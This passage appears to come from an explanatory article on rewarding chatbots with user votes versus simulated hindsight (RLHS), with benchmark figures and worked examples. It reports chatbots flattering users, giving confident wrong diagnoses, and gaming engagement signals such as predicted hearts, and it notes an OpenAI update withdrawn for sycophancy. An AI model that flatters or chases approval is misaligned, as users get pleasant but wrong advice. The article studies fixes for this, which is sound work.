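*RLHS* attempted to get the benefit of waiting for outcomes by simulating them. In its training method, a chatbot talks to a simulated user, who then makes a decision. A world model, in practice another language model, predicts what happens next. An evaluator sees both the conversation and the outcome, and judges which of two conversations served the user better. These judgements become the reward labels, and the rest of the training is unchanged.

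The world model never receives the conversation as input. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot's wording therefore cannot affect the model's errors, so those errors give the chatbot no incentive to distort anything.

Real shoppers made better purchases with a chatbot trained with hindsight than with one trained on immediate judgements. Training with hindsight also did better in simulations where the chatbot recommended restaurants and university courses. Revealing more of the outcome to the evaluator helped further. In the shopping simulations, satisfaction and utility were closer together when the evaluator saw all of the outcome (full hindsight) than when it saw only some of it (partial hindsight).

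Liang and colleagues trained the models only on shopping, but the benefits also extended beyond it. On a published set of tests for made-up facts, where higher is better, the original Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.44. It averaged 0.43 after training on immediate judgements and 0.50 after training with hindsight. On a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the scores in the same order were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667. The differences are modest and the models are small, but on both measures training on immediate judgements gave slightly worse results than no extra training.

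The simulated shops were an easy case because the researchers had written the table of facts. Nobody has such a table for a stranger's computer. A world model could instead simulate 100 computers that show the same error message. If 70 had a locked folder and 10 had an outdated program, B's advice would help on 70 and A's on 10, so the label would favour B. But if the world model wrongly treated outdated programs as the usual cause of this error, it would reward A every time. The chatbot would then learn the wrong diagnosis, even though it had no incentive to exaggerate. This is a serious risk when the chatbot and the world model have learned from similar data and share the same errors.

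Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages. Simulation also takes computing time, since every label requires a conversation, a decision and an outcome. Simulated hindsight is most promising where a program can produce the outcome instead of predicting it. For example, a developer could follow each answer's instructions on a real test machine with a locked folder and label the answer by whether the backup runs, which hardly depends on anyone's opinion.

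### Using votes to find faults

A developer can also stop using votes as rewards and use them to choose which conversations to read. OpenAI's account of the failed update supports this for negative votes. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", which is a weaker and safer claim than saying that a thumbs-up means something went right. Staff or another model can read the conversation, identify the fault, and write a test or a corrected answer.

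Meta's fix for a language problem shows what such reading can lead to. Its chat characters often replied in English to people writing in Hindi. After the team collected failures from live conversations and trained on corrected examples, the failure rate on a difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%. Nie and colleagues do not say that thumbs-down ratings revealed the problem, but users notice this kind of fault at once, and reviewers can confirm it without guessing at the user's feelings.

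Reading answers takes time, and reviewers who choose them by complaint find the faults that users can see. In the example, 12% of votes on A and 50% of votes on B are thumbs-down, so a team that read only complaints would open B about four times as often as A. The team would find that B is correct but has a poor manner, and could fix the manner. A's wrong diagnosis would stay in use because few people had objected to it. To find it, the team would also have to check a random sample of answers with a thumbs-up or no vote, ideally with a reviewer who knows about backups.

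### The case for keeping immediate votes

Thumbs votes are easier to collect than any of the alternatives, because millions of people already have the button in front of them. The votes come from the people who asked the questions, in their own languages and about their own problems. Han and colleagues began with hearts because annotators following a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. A developer that discards votes has to rely more on annotators, other language models, or the taste of its own staff, and each of these has biases that users can't correct.

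Votes also arrive quickly. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals in the two days after the GPT-4o release, and it considered user feedback, among other things, before withdrawing the update. The kind of feedback that had helped push the model in the wrong direction may therefore also have helped OpenAI notice the problem.

For some requests, users care mostly about how the answer feels. They can tell immediately whether a joke is funny, for example. Votes should also be reliable when an answer has an obvious fault, and a reward model trained only on votes about such faults would learn little from tone.

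Random disagreement among voters is not much of an obstacle either. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging, then trained some reward models only on the unanimous cases and others on one annotator's choice picked at random. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, both kinds of model were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for an untrained model. The researchers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Averaging many votes reduces random noise, but it does not remove a bias that voters share, such as a liking for reassurance.

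That suggests using votes only to choose between answers that have passed some other check. Han and colleagues propose something close to this for the chatbot that kept saying goodbye: rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two scores together. Suppose a third answer, C, gives B's correct diagnosis in A's friendly tone, with a feeling of +1 and a forecast of +1. Its expected approval is 0.88, the same as A's, so votes alone can't separate them. But if A has already failed on a test machine, the votes favour C over B by 0.88 to 0.50, and the user gets a working script from a pleasant chatbot. A developer can build a test machine for backup scripts, but there is no comparable test for advice on whether to leave a partner.
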